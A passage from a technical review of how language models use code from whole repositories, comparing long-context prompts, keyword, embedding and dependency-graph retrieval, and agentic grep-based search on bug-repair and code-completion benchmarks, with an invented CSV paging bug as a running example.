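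Maharaj and colleagues also asked the same 114 Java questions at six context lengths, so the scores can be compared across lengths. Without answer options, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 71.9 percent at 32,000 tokens and 69.3 percent at 1,024,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.0 percent at 32,000, peaked at 73.7 percent at 128,000, and fell to 53.5 percent at 1,024,000. Pro's decline may be real, but the questions are probably a weak test of reading. They concern four famous projects, including Elasticsearch and Kafka, and many are about general topics such as exception handling. Qwen2.5 72B, an older open model, scored 78.1 percent at 32,000 tokens, higher than either Gemini model at that length, which suggests that general knowledge of Java was enough to answer many of the questions.

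Studies disagree on where in the prompt the relevant code should go. Jiang and colleagues fixed 32 percent of bugs with the relevant files at the front of a million-token prompt, 26 percent with them at the end and 28 percent with them at random positions. Maharaj and colleagues found the opposite for questions about COBOL code. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 405B answered 40.0 percent correctly with the relevant code at the start, 46.7 percent with it in the middle and 60.0 percent with it at the end. The studies used different models, tasks and languages, so neither result supports a general rule for ordering files.

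### Repairs with the needed files in the prompt

The second half of LongCodeBench consists of 600 bug repairs, 100 at each length. The prompt contains the files that the project's programmers changed, plus randomly chosen files from the same repository, so recall is always complete. The model must return a Git patch with correct file names, line numbers and surrounding lines. If Git cannot apply the patch, the attempt fails. The table gives the percentage of bugs repaired.

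| Model | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 19 | 15 | 3 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 | 25 | 22 | 24 | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 6 | 5 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate at writing correct patches fell by half between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate held steady up to 256,000 tokens and then fell by more than two thirds. Both models had answered questions about as well with long inputs as with short ones, so a long input appears to reduce success at writing a correct patch more than at choosing an answer.

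GPT-4.1 had the best accuracy on questions at a million tokens but repaired almost no bugs at any length. Rando and colleagues suggest that newer models are becoming specialised, improving at some tasks and getting worse at others. Trouble with the patch format is at least as plausible, and would also explain why the repair score does not fall with length.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's results are the strongest reason to suspect that the prompt lowered scores on LongCodeBench. The model repaired between 1 and 6 percent of the bugs in LongCodeBench, but about a third of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with Jiang and colleagues' prompt. The bugs differ, which may explain part of the gap. But in LongCodeBench the model was instructed only to write a patch, while Jiang and colleagues instructed it to reason first and did not require line numbers. When they removed the instructions to reason step by step,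 the resolve rate on 100 tasks fell from 32 percent to 9 percent.

They also measured the effect of prompt length on the same tasks, keeping the needed files at the front and adding the others in order of relevance. As the prompt grew from 100,000 tokens to a million, the share of bugs that Gemini 1.5 Pro fixed fell from 39 percent to 31. This is the best available estimate of how much the extra code in a whole-repository prompt reduces accuracy, at least for one model from 2024. The eight-point loss is substantial, but about a third of the loss from leaving out the reasoning instructions.

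### Small models, malformed patches and agents

Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) drew a much stronger conclusion against long prompts in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*. They work at SambaNova, which sells access to models running on its own chips. They first ran three models as agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that gives the model little more than a command line. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, resolved 31 percent of the tasks. DeepSeek-R1-0528 resolved 30.3 percent and Qwen3-32B 15.2 percent.

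For the single-shot test, Raju and colleagues filled prompts of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens with code that a keyword search had ranked as relevant, and added every file that the correct patch changes. At 64,000 tokens, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B resolved 7 percent of the tasks and GPT-5-nano resolved none. The paper gives no resolve rates for 128,000 tokens. They infer that agents do well mainly because they divide a task into steps with short contexts, and that current models can't reason over long contexts.

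The gap between 31 successes and none is too large to be chance, but the two conditions differ in more than the length of the input. GPT-5-nano is the only model tested in both conditions, so the case for short contexts depends on one very small model. Qwen3-Coder never ran as an agent, and the other two models never received the long prompt.

Many of the failures were malformed patches. In one example printed in the paper, GPT-5-nano edited a file of the plotting library Matplotlib, but the line counts in the patch's header did not match the lines that followed. An agent can edit the file directly and, if a command fails, read the error message and try again, while the single-shot model gets only one attempt. Raju and colleagues did not report a single-shot run with the same patch format and a short prompt, such as 10,000 tokens containing only the needed files, which would have separated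 the effect of length from the effect of the format.

But the patch format can't explain every failure. Some patches changed files that did not exist, even though the right files were in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could evidently write valid Git patches, since 29 percent of its repairs succeeded at 32,000 tokens in LongCodeBench. Its decline at 128,000 tokens is therefore better evidence of a problem with length than GPT-5-nano's score of zero.

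The agent could also run the project's code, so it could test its first idea, see it fail and correct it. This advantage is unrelated to the size of the model's context. Jiang and colleagues gave their long-prompt system part of this advantage by testing eight patches before choosing one.

Raju and colleagues support their inference with the lengths of the agents' runs. DeepSeek-R1's successful runs averaged 8,538 tokens and its failed runs 15,554. Qwen3-32B's averaged 8,854 and 17,627. But an agent that can't find a fault keeps looking, so harder tasks produce longer runs even if the length does no harm. A test for harm would need to vary only the length of the history, keeping the task and the stage the same. Agents also don't always work in short contexts. CodeAct's runs on the same benchmark averaged 77,700 tokens, according to Jiang and colleagues.

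The experiment therefore shows that two small models performed very badly when they had to write a raw patch in one attempt from 64,000 tokens, but not that agents succeed because their contexts are short.

All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and none is close to the leading models of December 2026. With the same long prompt and a single attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro resolved 32 percent of 100 tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved 51 percent. That 19-point gain is more than twice the eight points that Gemini 1.5 Pro lost with a longer prompt. The absolute scores are therefore a poor guide to what Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would achieve, and the better models might also lose less as the prompt grows. But better models also improve agents, so progress alone does not favour either approach. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (August 2026)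 still treats choosing what enters the window as the central problem, because the useful part of a large repository is small and changes with the question.

### Following code from file to file

Having the right files in the prompt helps only if the model understands how they work together. In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this separately from length, using prompts of only 10,000 to 30,000 tokens. They took tests from 14 Python projects, hid the expected result in each, and asked seven models to work it out from the code, for a total of 858 questions. In one condition, the prompt contained the files that the test runs. In the others, a keyword search chose the files. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers.

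| Model | Exact files, 10,000 tokens | Search results, 10,000 | Search results, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1 | 58.5 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.6 | 54.1 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.4 | 53.9 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.7 | 50.7 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 51.9 | 40.4 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.8 | 36.0 | 40.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.8 | 34.1 | 36.7 |

Replacing the search results with the exact files raised accuracy by 8 to 15 points. Tripling the amount of retrieved code changed accuracy by less than 5 points in either direction. For these models, providing the right code helped more than adding roughly relevant code. Even the longer prompts are tiny compared with a repository, so the result can't be extended to prompts that contain a whole repository.

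Even with the exact files, the best model got almost a third of the answers wrong. Some of these errors were trivial, such as missing quotation marks around text, but most were wrong values. In practice an agent could run the test and read the result, so the task measures understanding of code more than usefulness in repairing it.

A second task is closer to the CSV bug, where the model has to get from the exporter to the paging helper. The model is given 20,000 tokens of files and must list the ones that a particular test runs through. When every file was relevant, DeepSeek-R1's precision was 95.2 percent but its recall was only 35.7 percent. When only a quarter were relevant, recall was 33.9 percent, so irrelevant files made little difference to the share of relevant ones it found. Wang and colleagues found that models tend to name the files that a test imports directly and miss those further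 along the chain. A whole-repository prompt includes the distant files, but a model with this weakness could still overlook them.

In *LoCoBench*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce attempted a much broader test. They generated 1,000 artificial projects in ten programming languages and derived 8,000 tasks from them, including bug investigation, new features and security analysis. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest overall, GPT-5 led on understanding a project's architecture, and Claude Sonnet 4 was particularly good at code comprehension. Bug investigation was among the harder tasks for most models. Only 30 percent of the overall score depends on whether the code compiles, passes tests and builds correctly on earlier work, and most of the rest comes from measures of design and quality.

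Scores fell from the easiest level, with nominal inputs of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, to the hardest, with 500,000 to a million. But the tasks also become more complex as the inputs grow, so the decline can't be attributed to length. The nominal sizes are also doubtful, because few of the projects could fill a prompt at the hardest level. The average project has 14,559 lines, or about 160,000 tokens at 11 tokens a line, and even a project of 40,000 lines has only 440,000 tokens. For each task, Qiu and colleagues also gave the models only a subset of the files, chosen using the links between them.

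### Public projects that models remember

Most of these tests use famous public code, which models may have memorized in training. In *Beyond Code Snippets*, Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can affect results. They collected 1,318 Stack Overflow questions about 134 Java projects and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on 482 of them. Both models scored every answer, including their own, from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the answer the asker had accepted.

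Without access to the code, Claude scored 6.59 on questions from before the end of its training data and 5.44 on later ones. GPT-4o's score fell from 6.97 to 5.97. Some answers reproduced the accepted answer almost word for word. Newer questions may also be harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop. Alebachew and colleagues never put a whole repository in the prompt, but their result matters for studies that do, because a good answer about a public project doesn't prove that the model used the code in the prompt.

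For LongCodeBench, Rando and colleagues removed questions that GPT-4 could answer without seeing the repository. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score at a million tokens fell from 83.4 percent to 66.0 percent after this step. The removed questions include some that need only general programming knowledge, and some that GPT-4 guessed correctly. The filter can't catch questions that another model can answer from memory but GPT-4 can't, and such questions become more likely as newer models train on more recent data.

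Wang and colleagues rewrote their tests with new inputs and results but left the rest of the code unchanged. With the exact files in the prompt, GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 66.6 to 58.8 percent and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 69.1 to 65.0 percent. They take this as a sign of memorisation. However, they also told the rewriting tool to produce more complex cases, so some of the drop may come from harder questions.

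Private code avoids the problem more directly. One of the sets Maharaj and colleagues used comes from an internal IBM transaction-processing system written in COBOL. Without answer options, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 48.9 and 52.9 percent at every length from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. The questions differed between lengths, but there was no sign of a collapse on long inputs of unfamiliar code. The model was wrong about half the time even at the shortest length, so prompt length was not its main difficulty on this code.

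If a model has memorized fixes from SWE-bench Verified, this could distort both the scores and the comparison between long prompts and agents. A model that has memorized a Django fix can find the faulty function among a million tokens without much reading, and an agent running on the same model can open the right file at once. Jiang and colleagues tested both methods only on public projects, so it is unknown which one benefits more from memorization. A company can't assume that a long prompt would also match an agent on its private code.

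## Retrieving code before the model reads it: keyword, embedding and dependency search

In Wang and colleagues' tests, models did better with the exact files in the prompt than with files from a keyword search, so a better search could reduce the difference. Retrieval has up to five stages: cutting files into chunks, indexing them, scoring them against a query, reordering the highest-scoring ones and filling the prompt up to a token limit.

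### Cutting files into chunks

A chunk is the smallest piece the search can return. The simplest method splits files into fixed windows, such as lines 1 to 50, then 51 to 100. Windows often overlap by a few lines so that a short definition at a boundary stays whole in at least one window. Syntax-aware methods instead use a parser such as tree-sitter to turn code into a tree of nested classes, functions and statements, then cut where those units begin and end.

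*Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* (Le-Anh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how splitting code badly into chunks can lead a model to write code that fails. The model had to complete a function that uses a file-system object. The search returned chunks containing the object's methods "isdir" and "listdir", but not "exists", which the function needed. The model instead called "isfile", which the object doesn't have, and the program crashed.

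Splitting code into whole functions did worst in the largest comparison of chunking methods, although functions seem the natural unit. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2026) combined four chunking methods with four search methods, five small models and nine settings. When completing calls to code elsewhere in the project, the models produced an exact match in 34.1 percent of cases on average without retrieval, 42.3 percent with function chunks and 46.2 percent with overlapping windows. One cause is that function chunks omit everything outside functions, such as constants. Functions are also often short, so the ten that the search returned could leave part of the token limit unused, but function chunks still did worst when the limit was low enough for them to fill it.

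Syntax-aware chunking does better when the chunks have similar sizes. *cAST* (2025) introduced a method that splits large syntax units and merges small neighbours. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that this method beat fixed windows by 4.3 points in recall among the top five results on a completion benchmark, and by 2.67 points in tasks solved on SWE-bench. In tests by Wu and colleagues, it came within 0.4 points of overlapping windows in Python and led by 1.1 points in Java, so the choice between the two matters little for accuracy.

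### Scoring by shared words

The usual keyword formula is BM25. It gives a chunk d points for each query word t that the chunk contains:

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / (f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L))

Here f(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, |d| is the chunk's length in words, and L is the average length. IDF makes rare words count more. A common version is ln((N + 1) / (n + 0.5)), where n of the N chunks contain the word. The constant k₁ limits how much repeating a word raises a chunk's score, and b sets the penalty for long chunks. Le-Anh and colleagues use the usual values, k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75.

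Suppose the query for the CSV bug is "CSV table export loses last row", and the index holds 2,000 functions averaging 120 words each. The exporter has 120 words, and the paging helper, split_pages, has 60. The splitter cuts names at underscores.

| Query word | Functions containing it | IDF | Times in exporter | Points | Times in helper | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| csv | 20 | 4.58 | 3 | 7.6 | 0 | 0 |
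| export | 40 | 3.90 | 2 | 5.6 | 0 | 0 |
| last | 200 | 2.30 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| row | 300 | 1.90 | 2 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| table | 400 | 1.61 | 3 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| loses | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 18.6 | | 3.0 |

The exporter has average length, so "csv" adds 4.58 × 3 × 2.5 / (3 + 1.5) = 7.6 points to its score. The helper is half the average length, which reduces the k₁ term to 1.5 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.94. Its one match, "last", scores 2.30 × 2.5 / (1 + 0.94) = 3.0 points. An Excel exporter of the same length, with the same counts except for "csv", would score 11.0 and rank far above the faulty function.

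The result changes when the query is the exporter's code, which calls split_pages and so contains the words "split" and "pages". If 30 functions contain "split" and 25 contain "pages", and the helper uses "split" once and "pages" four times, those two words alone give it 14.2 points. Keyword search has a large advantage when the query is code, because a function call has to repeat the function's exact name. But if the splitter doesn't cut at capital letters, a function named exportCsv stays a single word and matches neither "export" nor "csv".

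### Scoring by meaning

Embedding search can match texts that share no words. An encoder, usually a fairly small neural network, turns each chunk into a vector of perhaps 1,024 numbers. Its training pushes texts with related meanings towards similar directions. The program stores these vectors, encodes the query in the same way, and ranks the chunks by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = q · d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

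The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. An encoder might place "loses the last row" near code that cuts a list into pages, but it also has to place it nearer to that code than to the rest of the code. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) describes a search that missed normpath, an existing function that a model needed to write a new one. The similarity between normpath and the new function's signature was 0.592, below the cut-off of 0.792 for the five chunks the search returned.

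In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Scientific Code Understanding*, Nobile, Adelmann and Sadr (2026) built an index for a C++ physics library. A language model first wrote a plain-language explanation of each function, and the encoder then processed the explanation together with the code. For the paging helper, such an explanation might well mention rows and tables. The index also held summaries of files, folders and groups of functions that call each other, since no single function can answer a question about a whole module. A model with 9 billion parameters, running locally, averaged 0.795 out of 1 on 100 questions. This score was higher than those of larger models with the same index, and higher than those of the same models with the retrieval design of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Small models may be poor at running an agent's searches, so the result is weak evidence about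 leading models.

### Which search suits which query

*Practical Code RAG at Scale* (Galimzyanov, Kolomyttseva and Bogomolov, 2025) tested keyword and embedding search on two tasks with different kinds of query. In code completion, the query was the code just before a missing line. A model with 1.3 billion parameters read the retrieved code and then had to write the missing line, which always used classes or methods from other files. The table gives the percentage of lines the model wrote exactly right with two token limits, and the search time per million characters of repository.

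| Search method | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 55 | 60 | 0.2 |
| Overlap of whole lines | 46 | 57 | 0.02 |
| Embeddings (E5-large) | 39 | 52 | 3.3 |
| Nearest files in the folder tree | 37 | 55 | 0.0005 |

For bug localisation, each search method ranked the repository's files using the text of a bug report as the query. The rankings were scored with NDCG, which is higher when the faulty files are nearer the top. For a bug in a single file, NDCG equals 1 / log₂(rank + 1), so first place scores 1, second 0.63 and third 0.5. BM25 averaged 0.57, E5-large 0.59 and a commercial code encoder from Voyage AI 0.72.

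The commercial encoders ranked code better than BM25 but were much slower, with about 100 times the latency according to Galimzyanov and colleagues. The best encoder took 19 seconds per million characters, about 270 times as long as BM25's 0.07 seconds. But these times include encoding the entire repository for every query. A deployed system would encode the repository in advance and then process only the query and any changed files, so users would wait far less.

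Whether embedding search beats BM25 on plain-language queries depends on the encoder. E5-large barely did, and the two smaller E5 models scored below BM25, at 0.46 and 0.47. *Not All RAGs Are Created Equal* (Ke, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found BM25 ahead even with queries in English. On programming problems, BM25 raised a model's score from 15.2 without retrieval to 38.0, while the best of six open encoders reached 35.6. These tests searched a general collection that included Stack Overflow and GitHub code, not the repository under repair, and included no commercial encoder. In *RepoBench*, an older test by Liu, Xu and McAuley (2024), simple word overlap came close to encoders at choosing code to help predict the next line.

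Ke and colleagues also tested common additions to the pipeline:

- Rank fusion merges a keyword ranking with an embedding ranking by adding 1 / (60 + rank) from each list. A chunk in third place on both lists gets 0.0317, slightly more than one in first and tenth place, with 0.0307. The merged ranking never beat the best single method.
- In reranking, a slower model reads the query together with each of the top 20 results and reorders them. On the programming problems, the two rerankers lowered BM25's score by 9 and 12 percent.
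- Rewriting the query with a language model lowered scores on the same problems by 12 to 43 percent. However, expanding the query improved summaries of code with meaningless names by up to 8 percent.

The programming problems were precise and came with examples, so rewriting them could easily lose something important. The CSV report is vaguer, and a model that guessed at causes might add "pages" to the query and find the helper.

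### Larger budgets make the ranking less important

In the completion test, chunks of 32 to 64 lines did best at token limits up to about 4,000, and larger chunks did better at higher limits. At 16,000 tokens, whole files did as well as chunks. Chunks of 8 or 16 lines did poorly at every limit.

The choice of search method also mattered less as the limit rose. Picking the nearest files in the folder tree, which ignores their contents, trailed BM25 by 18 points at 4,000 tokens but by only 5 at 16,000. Wu and colleagues similarly found that increasing the retrieved code from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens improved the result by up to 4.2 points, while switching search methods on the same benchmark changed it by at most 1.1.

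In the CSV example, functions average 30 lines, or about 330 tokens, so a limit of 3,300 tokens leaves room for ten of them and excludes the helper. A limit of 100,000 tokens leaves room for about 300 of the 2,000 functions. The helper scores 3.0 points, more than any function of average length whose only match is a single "row" or "table", so it may well be included. With a large window, retrieval can therefore simply remove irrelevant code and leave the final choice to the model, as file selection did for Jiang and colleagues.

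Both completion studies used small models and at most 16,000 tokens, so extending these results to a million tokens is a guess. More text does not always help. Ke and colleagues found that most models did best on the programming problems with three retrieved documents, and Chroma found that distractors did more harm in longer inputs.

### Following calls and imports

A retrieval program can also follow the exporter's call to the helper, as the agent did in the CSV example. A call graph records such links, with functions as nodes and an edge from each function to every function it calls. An import graph links each file to the files it imports.

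Aider's *Building a better repository map with tree sitter* (2023) explains how the open-source coding tool uses a graph to produce a short overview of a repository. Tree-sitter finds where the code defines each class and function and where other code refers to it. Aider then links files that depend on each other, ranks them, and lists the most important definitions by file, with class names and function signatures. The list takes 1,000 tokens by default, or about 90 lines, and the model can request the listed files in full.

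The ranking is a form of PageRank, the method that Google first used for web pages. For a file i, the rank is

r(i) = (1 − α) · s(i) + α · Σ r(j) · w(j, i) / W(j)

The sum covers all files j that refer to i. Here w(j, i) is the number of references from j to i, and W(j) is the total number of references from j. The starting weight s(i) goes to the files already in the conversation, and α is usually 0.85. Docs.rs' *repo-mapper 0.0.1*, the documentation for a copy of Aider's ranking, describes the last step as a binary search for the largest set of definitions that fits the token limit.

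Suppose the exporter's file is open, a quarter of its references go to the helper's file, and the rest go to a formatting file. If those two files refer to nothing else and their rank flows back to the open file, the ranks are 0.54 for the exporter, 0.34 for formatting and 0.11 for the helper. The Excel exporter, a strong distractor in the keyword search, gets zero because nothing reachable from the open file refers to it. However, the map would show only the helper's signature, and the fault is in its body. Someone also has to open the exporter first, and in 2023 Aider still relied on the user to name the files that needed changing.

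Graphs miss links that the syntax doesn't express. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) uses tasks in which two files must contain the same value but neither may import it from the other, so no import graph can connect them. Graphs also take time to build and maintain. Sorokin and colleagues found that systems using graphs or repeated searches took 13 to 26 times longer to respond than their own method, which uses stored vectors. To save time, *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* proposes building only the part of the graph that a task needs, using a language model to choose where to extend it.

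Galimzyanov and colleagues found that tracing how data flows between files did worse than chunked BM25 when the limit was below 8,000 tokens and only matched it above that. Systems also use different graphs and search rules, as *How Should Agents See Code?* (2026) points out, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of link helps most.

### Code as structure instead of prose

Le-Anh and colleagues argue that chunking and similarity search were developed for ordinary text and suit code poorly. Their system, Hydra, indexes complete functions, classes and variables. When writing a new function, it considers only definitions in that function's file and the files it imports. A small classifier takes the new function's signature and description together with each candidate definition and estimates the probability that the function will use it. Hydra keeps every candidate above 25 percent and adds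 the five best BM25 results, which often show how existing code uses those definitions.

The system was tested on RepoExec, a set of 355 Python functions for a model to write. The table compares search methods that all use the same index of complete definitions. Recall is in percent, and the next column gives the percentage of the needed definitions that the model used. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote the functions, and the last column gives the percentage that passed their tests on the first attempt.

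| Search method | Recall | Needed definitions used | Functions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 54 | 50 | 20.8 |
| Embeddings | 55 | 46 | 19.9 |
| Dependency classifier | 92 | 52 | 22.0 |
| Classifier and BM25 (Hydra) | – | 53 | 23.3 |

The classifier found most of what keyword search had missed, but the pass rate rose by little more than a point, probably because the model often had the right function in its prompt and didn't call it, as the third column shows. Precision was also low, at 8 percent for BM25 and 11 percent for the classifier, so most of the retrieved definitions were irrelevant. Having some code from the repository mattered much more than having the ideal selection. GPT-4.1 mini passed 21.6 percent of the functions with no repository context, 39.2 percent with an older retrieval method and 43.6 percent with Hydra.

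Indexing complete definitions made a larger difference than the classifier. With BM25 as the search method in both cases, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate from 14.0 to 20.8 percent. This seems to contradict the poor results for function chunks in the study by Wu and colleagues, but Hydra's index also contains classes and variables. The Hydra study also compared it with chunks of 2,048 tokens, or about 186 lines, which is several times the size that worked best for small token limits. A window of about 50 lines would have been a fairer comparison.

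### Retrieving again while the model writes

A model may not need a particular definition until it is halfway through writing a function. RepoCoder (2023) addressed this by having the model write a draft, then using that draft as a new search query. The draft is code, so it may contain names that the original request lacked.

*Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents ACToR, a system that can search again while the model is writing code. In one of the paper's examples, a function had to remove the oldest item from a cache. The model wrote "self" where the correct code had "next", and everything after that went wrong. ACToR tries to catch such tokens, which make up 5 to 11 percent of the total. After each token, small classifiers examine the model's internal state. If they all flag the token, ACToR searches again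 using the code written so far, replaces the retrieved context and has the model choose the token again.

With CodeLlama 7B, ACToR passed the tests on 35.7 percent of CoderEval's 230 Python tasks in at least one of five attempts, compared with 30.9 percent for the best rival method, a gain of 11 tasks. On first attempts, the gain over the best rival was only one task. In a timing test with a smaller model, ACToR took 2.66 seconds per task, compared with 2.21 for a single search and 4.50 for RepoCoder.

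The method would be hard to use with the leading models of 2026 because it needs access to the model's internal state, which their providers don't offer. Each new search also changes text near the start of the prompt, which invalidates the key-value cache from that point on. Rebuilding the cache takes little computation with the 1,000 tokens of retrieved code that Duan and colleagues allowed, but it would take a lot with hundreds of thousands.

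### How a single search fails on the CSV bug

Suppose a search finds both the exporter and the helper. A third function, which prepares monthly statements, also calls the helper. Its programmer noticed the missing row and added a line that restores it whenever the last page is full, so a correct repair of the helper would make that row appear twice in the statements. The function mentions neither CSV nor exports, so BM25 ranks it low, and an encoder is unlikely to match it to the report. Hydra's rule misses it too, because the rule follows imports from a function to the code it uses, not to the code that calls it. A call graph search would find the function if it followed the edges backwards from the helper to all its callers.

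Near-duplicates cause a different failure. The library may have exporters for Excel, HTML and JSON that differ from the CSV exporter by a few lines, each with its own tests. All of them contain "export", "table" and "row", so they can fill most of the ten places. Removing near-duplicates before filling the prompt would make room for other code, but Galimzyanov and colleagues did not test this. Near-duplicates are more useful for writing new code. When Hydra had to write a function that converts snake_case names to camel case, BM25 found the function for the opposite conversion, which showed how to use the shared definitions.

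The index can also be out of date. If a programmer has moved the helper to another file since the last index update, the search returns the old path and the old text. The model may then write a sensible patch for a file that no longer contains the function. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that better chunking can't fix this. The index has to update whenever the code changes, but the chunking method affects how much work that takes. One new line at the top of a file shifts every fixed window below it, so the program has to re-encode the whole file. If the chunks follow function boundaries and the program identifies them by content instead of line number, it only has to re-encode the chunks that changed. Exact-match scores on a frozen repository don't measure this advantage of syntax-aware chunks.

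## Agents that search the repository as they work

Unlike a system that searches only once, an agent can use what it reads in one file to decide where to look next, so its later queries can contain names that the user who reported the bug never saw.

### From the bug report to a tested fix

Most coding agents search with ordinary command-line tools, mainly grep, which prints every line that contains a given string or pattern. The loop around the model can be very simple. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes mini-SWE-agent as about 100 lines of Python. The agent sends the conversation to the model, runs the command the model writes, appends the output to the conversation and repeats until the model submits a patch or reaches a limit.

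The table follows a smooth run on the invented CSV bug, with rough token counts for the output of each command.

| Command | What the output shows | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| List the folders | There is a folder of exporters | 500 |
| Search for "csv" | About 65 lines match, most of them in the exporter and its tests | 2,000 |
| Open 200 lines of the exporter | The exporter passes the table to split_pages | 2,200 |
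| Search for "split_pages" | The definition is in another folder; the exporter and the monthly statements call it | 200 |
| Open 60 lines around the definition | The loop stops one row early when the last page is full | 660 |
| Open 80 lines of the statement code | This code adds the missing row back itself | 880 |
| Export a table of 1,000 rows | The CSV file has 999 rows | 300 |
| Correct the helper and remove the statement code's extra line | The edits succeed | 400 |
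| Run the tests | All tests pass | 1,200 |

The command outputs total 8,340 tokens, and the agent has read 340 lines of code, or 0.6 percent of the library. Each call also includes all the earlier text, so if the instructions and the bug report take 2,000 tokens, the ten calls (nine commands and a closing message) process about 67,000 tokens. Reading the whole library once would take ten times as many. Most of the 67,000 tokens are cached reads, which are cheap.

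The search for "split_pages" also turned up the monthly statements, because grep lists the places that use a name as well as the place that defines it.

### Recovering from a bad first query

If the agent had started by searching for "loses the last row", grep would have printed nothing, because no line in the library contains that phrase. The empty result would have shown immediately that the search needed other words. An embedding search always returns the nearest pieces, even if none is relevant, so a failed search is harder to recognise.

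A poor query can also return something useful by accident. A search for "export" might lead to the Excel exporter, which also calls split_pages. If each search had an independent 50 percent chance of producing a useful lead, four searches would produce at least one about 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). Real searches are less independent, because one wrong idea about the bug can misdirect all of them.

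The agent can recover only if it notices its mistake. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the runs that missed many of the needed files failed in the same way. The agent had settled on a wrong file early and kept editing it. Reproducing the bug guards against this, because the CSV will still have 999 rows after an edit to the wrong file.

Searching step by step is slow. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2025) report in *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* that agents at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, often spent more than 60 percent of their first turn finding code. The company trained small models to run many searches in parallel, and says they match leading models at finding code in about a tenth of the time. In *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization*, Al Awad (2026) gave the search to cheaper general models.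 Depending on the model and the test, these scored 78 to 94 percent as high as the best model at placing needed files among their top three, and used 84 to 95 percent fewer tokens.

### How much of the needed code agents find

*CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) measures recall and precision separately from the resolve rate. It contains 1,136 repair tasks from 66 repositories in eight languages, chosen to favour bugs that few agents had solved and fixes that touch scattered files. For each task, experienced developers started from the project's own fix and marked the code it depends on. They then had GPT-5 attempt the repair several times with only the marked code. If any attempt passed the tests, another developer removed whatever looked unnecessary. If none did, other developers marked the code again.

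The marked code averages about 460 lines across four files. At 11 tokens a line, that is about 5,000 tokens, so a perfect selection for these difficult tasks would fill about 0.5% of a million-token window.

The table compares five scaffolds running GPT-5 on a 500-task subset. All figures are percentages.

| Scaffold | How it finds code | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Resolve rate |
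|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Shell commands | 68.2 | 70.9 | 60.6 | 30.1 | 47.2 |
| Agentless | Fixed steps, with embeddings | 60.9 | 35.2 | 46.1 | 31.8 | 45.2 |
| SWE-agent | Special commands for viewing and searching files | 72.6 | 53.7 | 47.6 | 22.8 | 49.0 |
| OpenHands | Special commands for viewing and searching files | 73.3 | 40.0 | 47.2 | 20.3 | 49.0 |
| Prometheus | A graph of the repository | 71.7 | 33.6 | 58.4 | 19.5 | 51.2 |

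The plain shell agent had the highest line recall and nearly the highest line precision. Three of the more elaborate scaffolds found slightly more of the needed files, but they selected many more unneeded ones. The paper reports a higher line-level F1 for Agentless than for the shell agent, 0.376 against 0.312. However, 0.376 is exactly the F1 computed from Agentless's average recall and precision, and the same calculation gives 0.402 for the shell agent.

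Prometheus solved the most tasks although fewer than a fifth of its selected lines were needed. Chance may explain part of this, since with 500 tasks the difference between two resolve rates can easily be off by three points. The scores also measure different things. Line recall counts every needed line equally, but a repair can depend on just one of them. Irrelevant lines lower precision even if the model ignores them. The scaffold also affects how the model writes and checks its patch, which can make up for a weaker search.

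Comparing models in the same scaffold gives a clearer pattern. The estimate of lines read is the average number of search rounds multiplied by the average number of lines per round.

| Model in mini-SWE-agent | Lines read | Line recall | Line precision | Resolve rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 430 | 58.8 | 37.4 | 53.0 | $0.76 |
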